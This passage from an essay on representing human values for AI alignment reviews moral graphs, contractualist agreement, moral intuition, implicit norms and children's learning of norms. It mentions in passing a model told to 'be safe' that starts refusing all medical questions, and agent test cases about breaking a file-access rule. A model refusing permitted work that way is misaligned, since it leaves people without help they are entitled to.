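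The graph contained only one small cycle, in which the arrows led back to where they started, so the judgements were largely consistent. In about 4% of cases, the researchers found no value that reconciled a conflict and left the choice to the model. They expect this to happen more often when one group can win only if another loses. They also don't know whether people in countries with very different cultures would converge as these Americans did.

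These results don't show how a model trained on the graph would behave, because Klingefjord and colleagues left training for later work. They suggested having people or a language model score each answer by how well it follows the winning card for that point in the conversation. To illustrate this, they prompted GPT-4 to look up suitable cards while one of them played a parent whose child was refusing Ritalin. In *Wise AI*, a funding proposal, Klingefjord planned to fine-tune an open model on data generated from the theory and have crowd workers assess it. In his final note on the grant, he mentioned that other funders had covered the cost of the work, but he reported no results.

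### What preferences and plain text leave out

Edelman and colleagues use this work as an example of a broader programme they call "thick models of value". These models restrict what can count as a value and how values can relate, without settling which values people should hold. Edelman and colleagues compare them to a type system in programming, which can stop a program from treating a name as a number but doesn't determine what the program is for.

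They share the Institute's complaint that preferences reflect habit and pressure as well as what people value. Economists have tried to correct for this by ignoring choices people make under influences such as addiction, or by asking what someone would prefer if she were fully informed. But somebody must decide which influences distort a choice and how much information is enough, and they can't work that out from a record of preferences.

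As with Bob's ratings, a ranking also does not show whether a change was an improvement. Edelman and colleagues give the example of a society that comes to reject slavery. A ranking would record only the reversal, but the society's members can cite principles about human dignity, and others can examine whether these justify the change.

Many developers now write down what they want from a model in ordinary language. Edelman and colleagues think this fails when the text has no structure. Suppose a developer tells a model to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers would help the student pass, refusing would help the student learn, and explaining the concepts without the answers might do some of both. "Be helpful" doesn't favour any of these, so the model relies on patterns in its training data and may decide differently next time. Developers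 can add another instruction when something goes wrong, but they can't predict how it will interact with the rest. For example, a model told to "be safe" might start refusing all medical questions.

These proposals describe four ways to give values more structure. Developers can limit the format, as values cards do by admitting only criteria that people regard as part of living well. They can require a link to practice, so that a norm counts only if a community actually accepts it. They can check whether a value or norm serves its purpose, for example whether people could justify it to one another. Or they can admit a new value only if it improves on an old one, as the arrows in the moral graph are supposed to show.

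In the exam case, a card might direct the model to attend to whether the student could solve the next problem alone. When a teacher will mark the work, an arrow might rank this card above one about finishing tasks quickly. The model would then explain the concepts without giving the answers, and anyone who disagreed could find the arrow and challenge it.

A developer could get much the same result with ordinary text that gives a reason, such as "An exam is meant to show what the student can do alone." The argument in *Full-Stack Alignment* is therefore stronger against short principles stated without reasons than against text in general. Anthropic's constitution for Claude gives many such reasons and also sets out which considerations usually take priority, and training on explanations in ordinary prose has had some success. Values cards are also text, and a model needs judgement to recognise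 "signs of genuine curiosity", just as it does to be helpful.

The graph's clearest advantage is that people can inspect it. They can see which cards apply in a context, who contributed them and how others voted. Edelman and colleagues also expect structured values to make a model's reasoning more reliable, but they report no experiment comparing a structured target with a well-explained document. They describe their approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

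Research published in 2026 suggests that most of the field uses simpler representations. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 prominent alignment papers from 2016 to 2024 and found that most didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences instead. Researchers who do study values usually represent them as categories, questionnaire items or profiles, according to the survey *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026). *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) draws on Klingefjord and colleagues' work but uses plain lists of values as its targets. One list comes from a version of Anthropic's constitution that researchers had split into 211 separate values. Such a list is easy to test, but it omits the explanations that connected the values in the original document.

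### Standards that people could agree on

The moral graph is meant to identify values that people recognise as wiser, while a related group of proposals aims to find rules that people with different values could accept. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) start from a similar criticism of preferences. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values. In their model of a decision, a person evaluates the options by several standards, tries to weigh the results against one another, and then acts.

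A person may not be able to weigh her reasons against each other. For example, she might have to choose between staying in a democracy, where she is likely to be poor, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to say that either is better, or that they are equally good. A utility function gives every option a single number, so it would have to rank one above the other or treat them as equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a good assistant should help her understand the options and leave the decision to her.

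They would therefore align an AI system with the standards for its role rather than with anyone's preferences. They point out that developers already do this to some extent. When a company asks people to compare two answers for harmlessness or truthfulness, it is asking them to judge by a standard rather than by their own tastes.

The people affected would negotiate these standards, much as in Scanlon's theory. If most users said they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, a system that added up preferences might supply such stories. A contractualist approach, which bases rules on agreement, could give copyright holders a veto if they could reasonably reject the majority's wishes.

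People might never agree on which norms an AI system should follow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a system could follow the norms people would have agreed to, and that each group can have its own norms where a system barely affects outsiders. For systems that could seriously harm others, they hope the parties will at least settle on minimal safety standards, and they give reasons for that hope but no guarantee. They also make a good point that adding up everyone's preferences instead would require people to agree on how much weight each person gets.

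Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, consider how a system could work out such agreements in practice. Bringing everyone together to negotiate takes a lot of time and resources, so they propose substitutes. A system might simulate the negotiation, predict what would happen if everyone acted the same way, or follow a rule from earlier agreements. It should put more effort into unusual or high-stakes cases.

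They give the example of a town that bans noise after 10 p.m. On New Year's Eve, one household has invited all the neighbours who would hear its party, and they have all agreed to late music. A police officer who didn't know this would reasonably enforce the rule. A system that knew about the agreement, and understood that the rule stands in for what neighbours would normally want, could justify an exception.

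In one version of the proposal, the system chooses the method, m, with the highest expected value of

Δu₁(xₘ) × Δu₂(xₘ) × … × Δu_N(xₘ) − C(m, xₘ)

Here xₘ is the arrangement the method recommends, and each Δu is how much one of the N people affected gains from it, compared with having no agreement. C measures the resources and effort needed to use the method, including computing time and the trouble of asking people. Economists call the product of the gains the Nash product.

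Suppose a host and one neighbour disagree about when a party should end. Ending at midnight gives the host a gain of 4 and the neighbour 3, for a product of 12. Ending at 2 a.m. gives them 7 and 1, for a product of 7. The 2 a.m. ending has the higher sum, 8 to 7, but midnight has the higher product, because the product is low when one person gains very little. The 10 p.m. rule gives them 1 and 4, for a product of 4, and following it takes no effort. Simulating a negotiation that leads to midnight is worth 12 minus the effort it takes. If the effort is 3, simulating is worth 9, which is better than following the rule. If the effort is 10, simulating is worth only 2, and the system should follow the rule.

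If the system added up rewards, doubling all the host's numbers could give the host extra influence. Multiplying avoids this, because every product doubles and midnight still comes first. But the scale matters again when the system subtracts the cost. With the host's numbers doubled and a cost of 10, the negotiation is worth 14 and the rule 8, so the system now negotiates. Someone therefore has to fix the scale of people's gains before the system can decide how much thought to give them.

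The formula also includes how much each person gains, but not why. That makes it a theory of bargaining more than of shared reasons, and it relies on the kind of numbers that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise. Levine and colleagues say their framework could instead aim for principles nobody could reasonably reject, but a system would then have to judge which objections are reasonable.

The researchers tested part of the idea by giving language models 240 cases that an AI agent might face. In one, the agent must decide whether to open a research collaborator's protected file when it can't reach the collaborator. In the easy half of the cases, breaking the rule would bring a small benefit to the rule-breaker alone. In the hard half, it would benefit everyone, including the person the rule protects. Models told to follow rules did well on the easy cases but poorly on the hard ones. Models that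 simulated a negotiation were nearly always right but wrote the longest answers. Models that first chose between the two methods came in between, with high accuracy and less effort than always negotiating.

The researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, basing those for the hard cases on what a negotiation would produce. The results therefore show that models can carry out the procedure and save effort on routine cases, but not that the procedure gives morally right answers. Models simply asked for a decision were also fairly accurate, though less so on the hard cases.

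Habermas's objection to running such tests by oneself also applies to a simulated negotiation. Smart and colleagues warn that when researchers replace human judges with language models, they may remove ways for people to contest the values that go into a system. The collaborator might have agreed to let the agent open the file, but she might also have had a reason for protecting it that nobody else knew.

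## The case that practice comes before reasons

Values cards, negotiated standards and model specifications all rely on people being able to say what they value. Some philosophers and psychologists doubt that people can do this well enough. People usually know how to treat one another before they can say why, and the explanations they give may have little to do with how they reached their judgements. Ruth, for example, winced as soon as she heard Tom's verdict on Leo's novel, and worked out her case against him on the way home.

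### Judging first and explaining afterwards

The best-known psychological account of this is the social intuitionist model, which Haidt (2001) proposed in *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail* as an alternative to theories in which people reason their way to moral judgements. Haidt defines a moral intuition as a judgement that appears suddenly in someone's mind, with a feeling of approval or dislike, without her being aware of any steps that led to it. Moral reasoning has steps, at least some of which she is aware of. Haidt claims that intuition usually causes the judgement, and that reasoning follows when somebody wants a justification.

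The model has six links, some within one person's mind and some between people. All six could have contributed to the quarrel about Leo.

| Link | What happens | After the dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Intuitive judgement | An intuition produces a judgement | Ruth hears Tom's remark and at once thinks it cruel |
| Post-hoc reasoning | The person looks for arguments to support her judgement | Ruth thinks of the six guests and Leo's four years of work |
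| Reasoned persuasion | Her arguments prompt new intuitions in someone else | Ruth describes Leo's face, and Tom begins to feel ashamed |
| Social persuasion | Her judgement influences someone without any argument | A guest who is fond of Ruth sides with her because she is upset |
| Reasoned judgement | The person reasons her way to a conclusion against her intuition | Ruth decides that Leo needed the warning, though the remark still feels cruel |
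| Private reflection | Thinking about the case prompts a competing intuition | Ruth imagines a friend asking her the same question, and feels some sympathy for Tom |

Haidt thinks reasoned judgement and private reflection are uncommon, except perhaps among philosophers. People seldom question their own views, and logic is likely to override an intuition only when the intuition is weak and they have attention to spare. Otherwise, they may state a reasoned judgement while still holding their original intuition.

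Haidt compares someone defending a moral judgement to a lawyer building a case rather than a judge looking for the truth. If a friend tells you that Robert treated her badly, you will probably take her side without considering Robert's reasons. If Robert is your friend too, you may think harder, but you are more likely to argue it out with her than to reason alone. The argument will probably bring your views closer together if one of you starts without a strong intuition, but it may push them further apart if you both feel strongly and disagree. Haidt's evidence includes interviews in which people kept to a moral verdict after all their reasons for it had failed. But much of his evidence comes from research on other kinds of judgement, so he presented his model as plausible rather than established.

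The model leaves more room for shared reasons than it first appears to, because in it reasoning does influence judgement when people talk to one another. Haidt says that arguments persuade by prompting new intuitions, not by compelling logic. But when Ruth describes Leo's face, she points out a fact that counts against the remark, and that fact is a reason no matter how quickly Tom responds to it.

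Social persuasion is more of a problem for the Meaning Alignment Institute. The guest who sides with Ruth because he is fond of her has adopted her verdict without any reason of his own. If most moral agreement spreads like this, people may cite shared reasons that didn't produce their agreement. Haidt's model includes both kinds of persuasion but doesn't measure how much agreement each produces. He also stresses that the model describes how people judge, not how they should. He cites work showing that following moral intuitions often leads to bad results in public policy, so perhaps people should reason more than they do.

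### Becoming good by practice

If moral judgments come mostly from intuitions, it matters how people acquire good ones. In Book 2 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argued that they do so by practice. He thought that intellectual virtue comes mostly from teaching, but moral virtue comes from habit. Nobody can train a stone to rise by throwing it up ten thousand times, but people are by nature able to acquire virtues. They become builders by building, and they become just by doing just actions. Practice can also go wrong, since playing the lyre produces bad players as well as good ones, so learners need a teacher. Good legislators do something similar for a whole city when they form habits in its citizens.

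In *Book 10*, Aristotle explains why argument can't replace this training. Someone who lives by his emotions won't listen to an argument against what he is doing, and wouldn't understand it if he did. He must first learn by habit to enjoy what is noble and hate what is base, as a farmer prepares the soil before sowing. On this view, Ruth can reason with Tom only because his parents made him apologise to people he had hurt, until he began to mind hurting them.

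Aristotle compares forming good habits to preparing soil for seed. Argument is the seed, so it is still needed, but it has to come after habit. Explanations can improve someone who already cares about the right sort of thing, but they are unlikely to make someone start caring.

### What a rule leaves out

McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979) developed Aristotle's view into an argument that no set of rules can capture what a good person knows. A kind person, in his account, reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness. This differs from a lioness's instinct to defend her cubs, because the kind person's reason for acting is that the situation requires it. The kind person may be unable to say much more than that. She need not even have the word "kind", and may think of what she does only as "the thing to do".

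The rule "Be gentle with people's feelings" doesn't capture everything a kind person knows, because sometimes the important fact is that someone has a right to something, even though giving it to her will upset somebody else. A teacher who gives a prize to the wrong child because the child who deserves it will cry less isn't being kind. A kind person must also recognise what fairness requires, and McDowell thinks the same is true of every other virtue. He concludes that virtue is a single, complex sensitivity. However carefully someone drafts a code to describe it, there will be cases where applying the code mechanically strikes a kind person as wrong, even though she hasn't changed her mind.

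Ruth had this trouble with "cruel". After Tom mentioned the doctor, she could say that a remark is cruel if it hurts someone, he can't do anything with it and the speaker had no need to make it. Suppose a guest then mentions a party Leo wasn't invited to. The remark meets all three conditions, but it is thoughtless rather than cruel. Ruth might add that the speaker must know the remark will hurt. But Leo's sister teases him about his spelling, knowing that it stings a little, and he teases her about her driving, and neither of them is cruel. Each time, Ruth can tell that her rule is wrong before she has a better one, so she must be relying on something besides the rule.

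Giving each consideration a weight wouldn't solve the problem. McDowell holds that when a brave person sees that she must act, the danger gives her no reason to run away, not even an outweighed one. One could represent this by setting the weight of danger to zero in such situations, but someone would have to specify which situations those are, and McDowell doubts that anyone could list them all in advance.

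McDowell uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein to answer the possible objection that Ruth is following a complete rule she can't yet put into words. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2, and the pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000. He then writes 1004 and 1008, and insists that he is doing the same as before. Nothing he had written up to 1000 ruled this out. Even if he had said, "I'm adding 2 each time," he would still have to apply those words to each new number, and he could do so in his own odd way.

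McDowell thinks we can be confident that a pupil who has learned to add 2 will write 1002 after 1000. Imagining a rule that works like a machine in the pupil's mind doesn't support this confidence, since our only evidence for the machine is the behaviour we want it to explain. Following the philosopher Stanley Cavell, McDowell bases the confidence on what people share, including their sense of what is similar to what, what is funny or outrageous, and what counts as a rebuke. Wittgenstein called this background "forms of life". If even arithmetic depends on it, the lack of a formula doesn't make moral judgement less rational.

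This also helps explain how people learn so much from a few cases. Someone tells or shows a pupil what to do in those cases, with some talk about why, and the pupil goes on to handle new ones. McDowell admits that this is remarkable, but he thinks it would be even harder to explain how the pupil could guess a universal formula from the same few cases.

But the argument about adding 2 applies to demonstrations as well as explanations. The numbers up to 1000 are a demonstration, and either 1002 or 1004 could come next, much as one pattern of behaviour fits many reward functions. Examples and explanations both depend on a learner who already finds the right things similar. McDowell attributes this shared sense of similarity to a common human nature and way of life, so his account gives no assurance that a learner with neither would have it.

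McDowell also leaves plenty of room for argument. When people disagree about a hard case, one of them may say, "Don't you see?", and can often add a better description of the case or a reminder of what the disputed concept is for. Suppose a man is about to leave for a party when he hears that a friend is in trouble. His idea of how to live affects which of the two facts strikes him as important. If someone tells him that the friend has been alone all week, the party may no longer seem to matter. Such remarks don't prove anything, but McDowell counts them as appeals to reason. Haidt would describe the same conversation as one person triggering an intuition in another. McDowell would add that the new intuition may be correct, because the friend needs him.

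### Agreeing on what to do but not on why

People can also share a practice while disagreeing about its basis. Sunstein (1995) writes in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that people with different principles try to resolve legal disputes by agreeing on a result and a fairly narrow explanation for it. When they disagree about something abstract, they move to something more particular. Sunstein considers this an important source of social stability and a way for people with different outlooks to show one another respect. In his Tanner Lectures, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, he suggests that such agreements also matter in democratic discussion and many other parts of social life.

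Suppose a five-member town council is considering a ban on Sunday morning deliveries to shops. Two councillors want people to keep the Sabbath, two want drivers and shop workers to have the same day off, and one wants quiet. All five support the ban and can accept the narrow explanation that Sunday mornings should be different from other mornings.

Then a resident asks the council to state the ban's purpose in the bylaw. Suppose each councillor will vote only for a purpose she shares. A bylaw meant to honour the Sabbath gets two votes, one meant to protect workers' rest gets two, and one meant to reduce noise gets one. None gets the three votes it needs, so the town loses a rule that the whole council wanted.

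Interviews about people's deeper values could do similar damage. In Klingefjord and colleagues' trial, the card about following one's religion seemed to describe something people of all faiths could share, but only because it left out the participant's restriction to Christians. In the method's favour, its interviewers move from slogans towards the particular things people notice when they choose. Sunstein describes people also moving towards particulars when they can't agree on principles.

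The councillors still had a modest reason in common. They wouldn't have agreed so readily if someone had proposed banning Sunday deliveries "because I feel like it". Sunstein's account therefore suggests that people need some shared reasons, but not shared foundations.

### Norms that nobody can state

Some practices don't have even a narrow explanation that everyone would recognise. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, give these practices a central place in their account of how people live together. They argue that societies function despite disagreements that no argument will remove, because they have ways of preventing and resolving conflict, and one of the most important is a shared sense of what is appropriate.

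One account defines norms by sanctions, which are words or acts that convey approval or disapproval. A sanction may be as mild as a nervous laugh or a blast on a car horn. On this account, behaviour is normative when many people who don't know one another regularly encourage it, or discourage the alternative, because others have done so before. Newcomers learn norms by noticing what people approve of and what gets others into trouble.

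A norm is explicit if a community can state it in standard words, as with laws and proverbs, and implicit if people can recognise violations but have no agreed way to state the rule. In countries where people tip, for instance, diners can tell when a tip is too small, but few could write down a formula for the right amount, because it depends on the restaurant, the service and much else. Explicit and implicit norms can conflict. On a road where the limit is 65 miles an hour but everyone drives at 75, other drivers may honk at someone who obeys the limit.

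Leibo and colleagues doubt how much explicit norms can guide behaviour. A proverb has to be short enough to remember, so it can't cover complicated situations in much detail. Laws can be more detailed, and when courts and police enforce them, they often override implicit norms in public. Explicit rules also work well when people have no habits to fall back on, as when someone plays a new card game. But Leibo and colleagues think implicit norms guide far more of what people do, and usually override explicit ones when nobody is there to approve or disapprove.

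They explain the difference with a theory in which a person decides what to do by completing a pattern, much as a language model continues a text. An explicit norm is like an instruction earlier in the text, which the person has to recall and apply, so a distraction can easily interfere. An implicit norm is already part of the network that completes the pattern. Repetition can turn explicit norms into implicit ones. People may at first obey a new law only when someone might catch them, but after enough practice they may obey it even when they are alone.

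Leibo and colleagues conclude that alignment is a poor way to think about governing AI. They associate it with the assumption that there is an underlying objective everyone would endorse, and they worry that pursuing it will lead one group to impose its values on others. They would rather aim for AI systems that behave appropriately in each setting. An assistant for writing comedy should behave differently from one for customer service, and a fantasy game can include violence that would be wrong in a kindergarten. Many such settings are rare, and their norms are hard to put into words, so developers couldn't write a rule for each.

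Learning from human language may supply much of what the rules would leave out. Researchers once worried about how to specify that a cleaning robot should throw away stray sweet wrappers but keep stray phones. Leibo and colleagues point out that a language model has already learned which of these probably belongs to someone, and can be told to act as a human janitor would. They expect its failures to look more like falling out of that role than like indifference to common sense, because the strongest models at the time had learned mainly by imitating people. Reinforcement learning has since become a larger part of training, and they themselves say that systems built that way had seemed likely to develop alien goals.

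A system that learned only what a community approves of would also learn its bad practices, as a newcomer to Leo's circle would. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that a shared sense of what is appropriate can stabilise bad behaviour, and they discuss people such as Rosa Parks, who deliberately broke a norm to weaken it. They add that such attempts often fail because a norm changes only when many people change what they approve of. Someone who wants others to join her will usually have to tell them what is wrong with the norm.

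### What argument adds to practice

Mercier and Sperber (2011), in *Why do humans reason?*, agree with Haidt that people tend to look for support for what they already believe, and they explain this by the function of reasoning. Listeners are cautious because they would be easy to mislead if they believed everything they heard. If they won't take a speaker's word for something, she can start from a claim they already accept and show that accepting her conclusion is more consistent than rejecting it. According to Mercier and Sperber's argumentative theory, reasoning evolved mainly to produce and evaluate such arguments. Someone making a case can therefore look for support and neglect the objections, because the other side will raise them.

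The theory predicts that people will reason better together than alone. In a well-known puzzle, the Wason selection task, a person sees four cards marked E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. She must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. About 10% of people get it right alone, but Mercier and Sperber report that the figure reached 80% when people worked in groups. Transcripts show that most participants changed their minds only when an argument convinced them, rather than deferring to whoever seemed cleverest.

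Discussion doesn't always help. When everyone in a group already agrees, they hear more arguments for their view and become more certain of it. Also, anyone can check the answer to the puzzle, but not whether Tom was cruel. We therefore can't use the 80% figure to estimate how often moral arguments succeed, but it is a good reason not to judge reasoning by how people reason on their own.

Mercier (2011) recounts in *The Argumentative Theory* that Haidt welcomed his paper with Sperber. The two theories have much in common, and Mercier and Sperber even hold that people judge an argument by an intuition about whether its conclusion follows. The main difference is that Haidt thinks moral discussion rarely persuades anyone, while Mercier and Sperber cite studies in which people who disagreed often came closer to agreement after talking.

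Arguments can also shape habits that later seem to come before any argument. A young person may feel disgusted when someone lights a cigarette in a restaurant, even if she has never thought about why. Her disgust may exist partly because earlier campaigners argued that smoke harms other people. Leibo and colleagues, drawing on Haidt, describe how someone justifies an act after the fact, others repeat the justification, and it eventually becomes one of the causes of similar acts. Aristotle's legislators, too, had to decide which habits to form. Repeating a justification can also entrench a bad argument, such as the claim in Leo's circle that real writers can take public criticism.

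New cases also require reasons that an established practice didn't. Suppose the councillors drop the statement of purpose and pass their ban on Sunday deliveries. A shop then asks them to exempt its silent electric van. The councillor who wanted quiet would allow it, but the other four refuse, two because of the Sabbath and two because the driver needs a day off. They can turn the shop down without discussing their principles.

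The next applicant has silent vans that drive and unload themselves. The two councillors who want to keep the Sabbath oppose the application, but the other three don't. Past practice can't settle the matter, since each councillor can sincerely say that her answer continues it. The council can still vote, and it will approve the vans by three to two. The two who lose will ask why an exception is justified, and the majority will have to say what it thinks the ban was for.

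## Evidence on whether people settle what is good by giving reasons

The town councillors could leave their reasons unstated until a new kind of van came along and they had to explain themselves. Researchers have tried to measure how well real people can settle what is good by watching one another, and what changes when somebody gives a reason. The effect of a reason is hard to isolate because it often comes from an adult with authority or together with a promise, and many experiments can't separate these effects.

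### What children learn by watching

Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011), in *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, tested 64 three-year-olds in German daycare centres. In one task, a man took some odd objects from a box and used a suction cup to push a small block across a polystyrene board until it fell into a gutter. Nobody told the children that there was a right way to do this, and they could then try it themselves. Afterwards, a puppet called Max got the block into the gutter by tipping the board, and the researchers counted how often children objected, with remarks such as "No! It does not go like this!"

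Half of the children saw the man behave as if he knew the objects and what to do with them, and they objected in about 2.5 of the four tasks on average. The others saw him behave as if he were making it up on the spot, and they objected in 1.1 on average. It made no difference whether he addressed the child or sat at another table talking to himself. Children objected in only one of the 20 cases where they hadn't copied him at all.

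Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, removed the remaining hints in two experiments, each with 48 three-year-olds. In the second, a woman pulled junk out of a rubbish bag, laughed at it and did something pointless with it, such as pushing a damaged snail shell forward with a piece of wood. The puppet then pushed the shell in a slightly different way. Across four tasks, children objected 94% of the time if she had shown them the action, 81% if they had only seen her do it on purpose, and 19% if she had seemed to do it by accident. The first experiment used objects from the woman's own bag and found the same pattern, with somewhat higher rates.

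Each condition had only 16 children, and Schmidt and colleagues call the rates of objection rather low, though some children may have been too shy to speak up. Overlapping teams ran the 2011 and 2016 studies, so an independent replication would help. Still, all three experiments suggest that a three-year-old can start enforcing a norm after seeing an act, without hearing any reasons.

The children with the snail shell also enforced a norm that didn't exist. The woman was only playing, but they thought she was showing how it is done, much as the robot might misread the person making coffee for the boss. It also didn't matter how anyone pushed the shell. The experiments are therefore better evidence about conventions, such as how to lay a table, than about cruelty or theft.

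### Reasons between children

Köymen, Jurkat and Tomasello (2020), in *Preschoolers refer to direct and indirect evidence in their collaborative reasoning*, found that even three-year-olds can point out a fact to a partner as a reason for a joint decision, sometimes without speaking. In a study of 24 pairs, Köymen, Rosenbaum and Tomasello (2014) found that five-year-olds gave more justifications than three-year-olds, more often stated what connected a reason to its conclusion, and agreed more often. Preschoolers also fit their reasons to what a partner already knows, according to Köymen, Mammen and Tomasello (2016), in *Preschoolers use common ground in their justificatory reasoning with peers*.

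People leave a lot unsaid when they give moral reasons. Mammen, Köymen and Tomasello (2018), in *The reasons young children give to peers when explaining their judgments*, asked pairs of three- and five-year-olds to identify and punish wrongdoers. Some wrongdoers had broken a local rule by putting a toy in a box of the wrong colour, and others had done something immoral, such as stealing. When children justified a punishment for misplacing a toy, they mostly cited the rule ("He must put yellow toys in the yellow box"). For the theft, they mostly just said "He stole", presumably because they expected their partner to know already that stealing is wrong.

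"He stole" is a shared reason in the sense the Meaning Alignment Institute needs, because either child can cite it to the other. But it persuades only someone who already objects to stealing. Mammen and colleagues write that moral justifications work, if they do, by invoking values the speakers share. So children's arguments seem to apply shared values to a case more than they create them. These studies record how children talk but don't show how often a reason changed a partner's mind. Children do seem to think good reasons should change minds, since *The early ontogeny of reason-giving* (Köymen and Tomasello, 2020) reports that they prefer partners who give way to such reasons.

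### Practising and preaching

The best-known comparison of words and deeds is an experiment that the psychologist J. Philippe Rushton published in 1975. In it, 140 children won tokens in a game and could keep them or donate some to a poor child. They first watched an adult play the game and either give generously or behave selfishly. The adult then spoke in favour of giving, taking, or neither. The psychologist Adam Grant retells the results in an essay in Mockingbird's *Moral Children and the Parents Who Praise Them* (2014).

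After seeing a generous adult, children gave 85% more than the norm, whether or not the adult had also praised giving. After seeing a selfish adult, they gave less, whatever the adult said. Two months later, the children who had watched the adult give in silence gave the most, 31% more than those who had seen the same generosity and heard a speech about it.

Grant's own figures suggest that what adults say affects children's generosity, although he concludes that children learn it by observing their role models and not by listening to them. Children who saw an adult give and then heard the adult recommend selfishness gave only 49% more than the norm, rather than 85%. Rushton's abstract also reports that preaching had an effect in the long run, which is hard to reconcile with Grant's conclusion.

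What the preacher says also seems to matter. In *Content of preachings and power of the model/preacher*, children could anonymously donate part of their earnings after an adult had spoken to them. Empathic appeals, which draw attention to other people's feelings, made the children more generous no matter who delivered them. This is some evidence that children don't merely obey whoever is in charge. Such appeals are also closer to reasons than "You ought to give" is.

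In at least one large study outside the laboratory, talking to children about giving worked better than setting an example. *Raising Charitable Children* (Ottoni-Wilhelm, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) used a national American survey in which the same 903 children were interviewed twice, about five years apart. The children reported whether they had given any of their money to charity, and a parent reported whether they ever talked to the child about giving. The child's probability of giving rose by about 13 percentage points when a parent had started talking about it between the two interviews, but hardly changed when a parent had started giving to charity.

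Comparing each child with herself at another age removes lasting differences between families, such as their religion, but not changes in the child that might lead a parent to speak. The true effect is larger than 13 points if parents talk about giving because a child has lost interest in it, and smaller if they talk because the child has become interested. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues think the first is more likely, so they treat 13 points as a minimum. When they compared siblings interviewed at the same time, their estimate fell below 3 points and they couldn't distinguish it from zero. But this comparison was imprecise because only 13% of parents had talked to only one sibling.

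Parents' example may have had so little effect because children didn't see it. In the laboratory, an adult gives away tokens in front of the child, whereas a parent may donate online when the child isn't there. The survey had no questions about what children knew of their parents' giving. It also had none about what parents said to their children, so some of the 13 points may come from requests and reminders rather than from reasons.

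### Fifty-nine words about stickers

Rottman, Zizik and colleagues (*The moral, or the story?*, 2020) tested what happens when an adult gives children an argument against a principle they already follow. Children divided eight prizes between two other children, one of whom had done more work. Some gave each child four, and others gave more to the harder worker. The children dividing the prizes got nothing themselves, so selfishness couldn't affect their choice.

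In one experiment, 101 six- and seven-year-olds divided stickers between two boys, one of whom had worked harder. An adult then gave each child a 59-word argument for the principle the child hadn't followed. A child who had divided the stickers equally might hear that the harder-working boy should get more, either because each boy should have what he earned or because the boys would have been happier that way. The adult left, and a different person ran the task again. This time, 67% of the children switched principles, compared with 22% in a separate group of 32 children who had heard only facts about beavers.

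The appeal to what people deserve swayed 72% of children and the appeal to feelings swayed 64%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers call the first appeal reasoned and the second emotional, but making a boy happy is also a reason to divide stickers a certain way, so both appeals gave children a reason.

However, no group heard the adult recommend the other principle without giving a reason. The adult always said that the other way was "much better", and some children may have deferred to this. There is a hint that the reasons had some effect, since children who switched to rewarding the harder worker often explained their choice by how hard each child had tried. Nobody who had rewarded work from the start had given that explanation.

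Rottman and colleagues also tried picture books. A story about beavers who learn a better way to divide their wood did not change how children treated other children, although most of them agreed with the book about the beavers. A story about prizes in an art class did change it, and so did a video of the art teacher explaining the same change of mind. The effect was still there about three weeks later. Children could apply a lesson when the new case looked like the old one, but they did not apply the beavers' principle to other children, even when the book gave reasons for it.

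### Adults who have already decided

Adults are harder to persuade. Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, asked people to choose between two options in moral dilemmas, showed them reasons for the option they had chosen, for the other option, or for both, and then asked them to choose again. People changed their minds more often after seeing only opposing reasons than only supporting ones, but the difference was consistently small. In every condition, most people kept to their first decision, and that decision predicted their final one far better than the reasons did.

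Part of the explanation is that people rated the reasons unfairly, favouring those on their own side even when they said they had reached their first decision by deliberating. Ahmadi (2019), in *Ineffectiveness of Rational Reasons in Changing Moral Decisions*, came to a similar conclusion in Iran.

This result fits Haidt's comparison with a lawyer. But Mercier and Sperber wouldn't expect much effect either, because the participants read a list on their own, with nobody to answer their objections or drop a point that had failed to persuade them. A moral dilemma also has reasons on both sides, so a person who has already weighed the obvious ones may be right not to change her mind on seeing them again.

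Reflection can still affect a judgement people haven't yet made. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* reports three experiments, with 165, 249 and 503 participants. In all three, people who had to think about their reasons before judging were more sensitive to moral norms than people who had to rely on intuition. This suggests that reasons influence people more before a decision than after it, although nobody in these experiments was trying to persuade anyone else.

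### The holiday in France

Haidt's best-known evidence against the power of reasons comes from interviews that he and two colleagues conducted with about 30 students and reported in a 2000 paper that never appeared in a journal. In one of the stories they used, a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, have sex once while on holiday in France. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Students often said at once that this was wrong and mentioned birth defects or emotional damage. When the interviewer reminded them that the story ruled these out, many admitted that they had run out of reasons but still said it was wrong, a response psychologists call moral dumbfounding.

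In 2015, Edward Royzman and two colleagues objected that many people don't believe the story. A reader may accept that Julie and Mark know of no harm to themselves, and still think that they might have been harmed, or might yet be. That doubt is a reason to condemn the act, and the interviewer has told the reader to ignore it but has not refuted it. When Royzman's team excluded participants who doubted that the act was harmless, or who thought that breaking such a norm was wrong in itself, very little dumbfounding remained.

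Stanley and two other researchers (2019) found more direct support for this objection. People judged the taboo acts more severely when the researchers drew their attention to harm that could have happened but hadn't. The risk of harm can be a reason to condemn an act even if no harm results, as when a drunk driver gets home safely. People's judgements of the taboo acts therefore weren't entirely insensitive to reasons.

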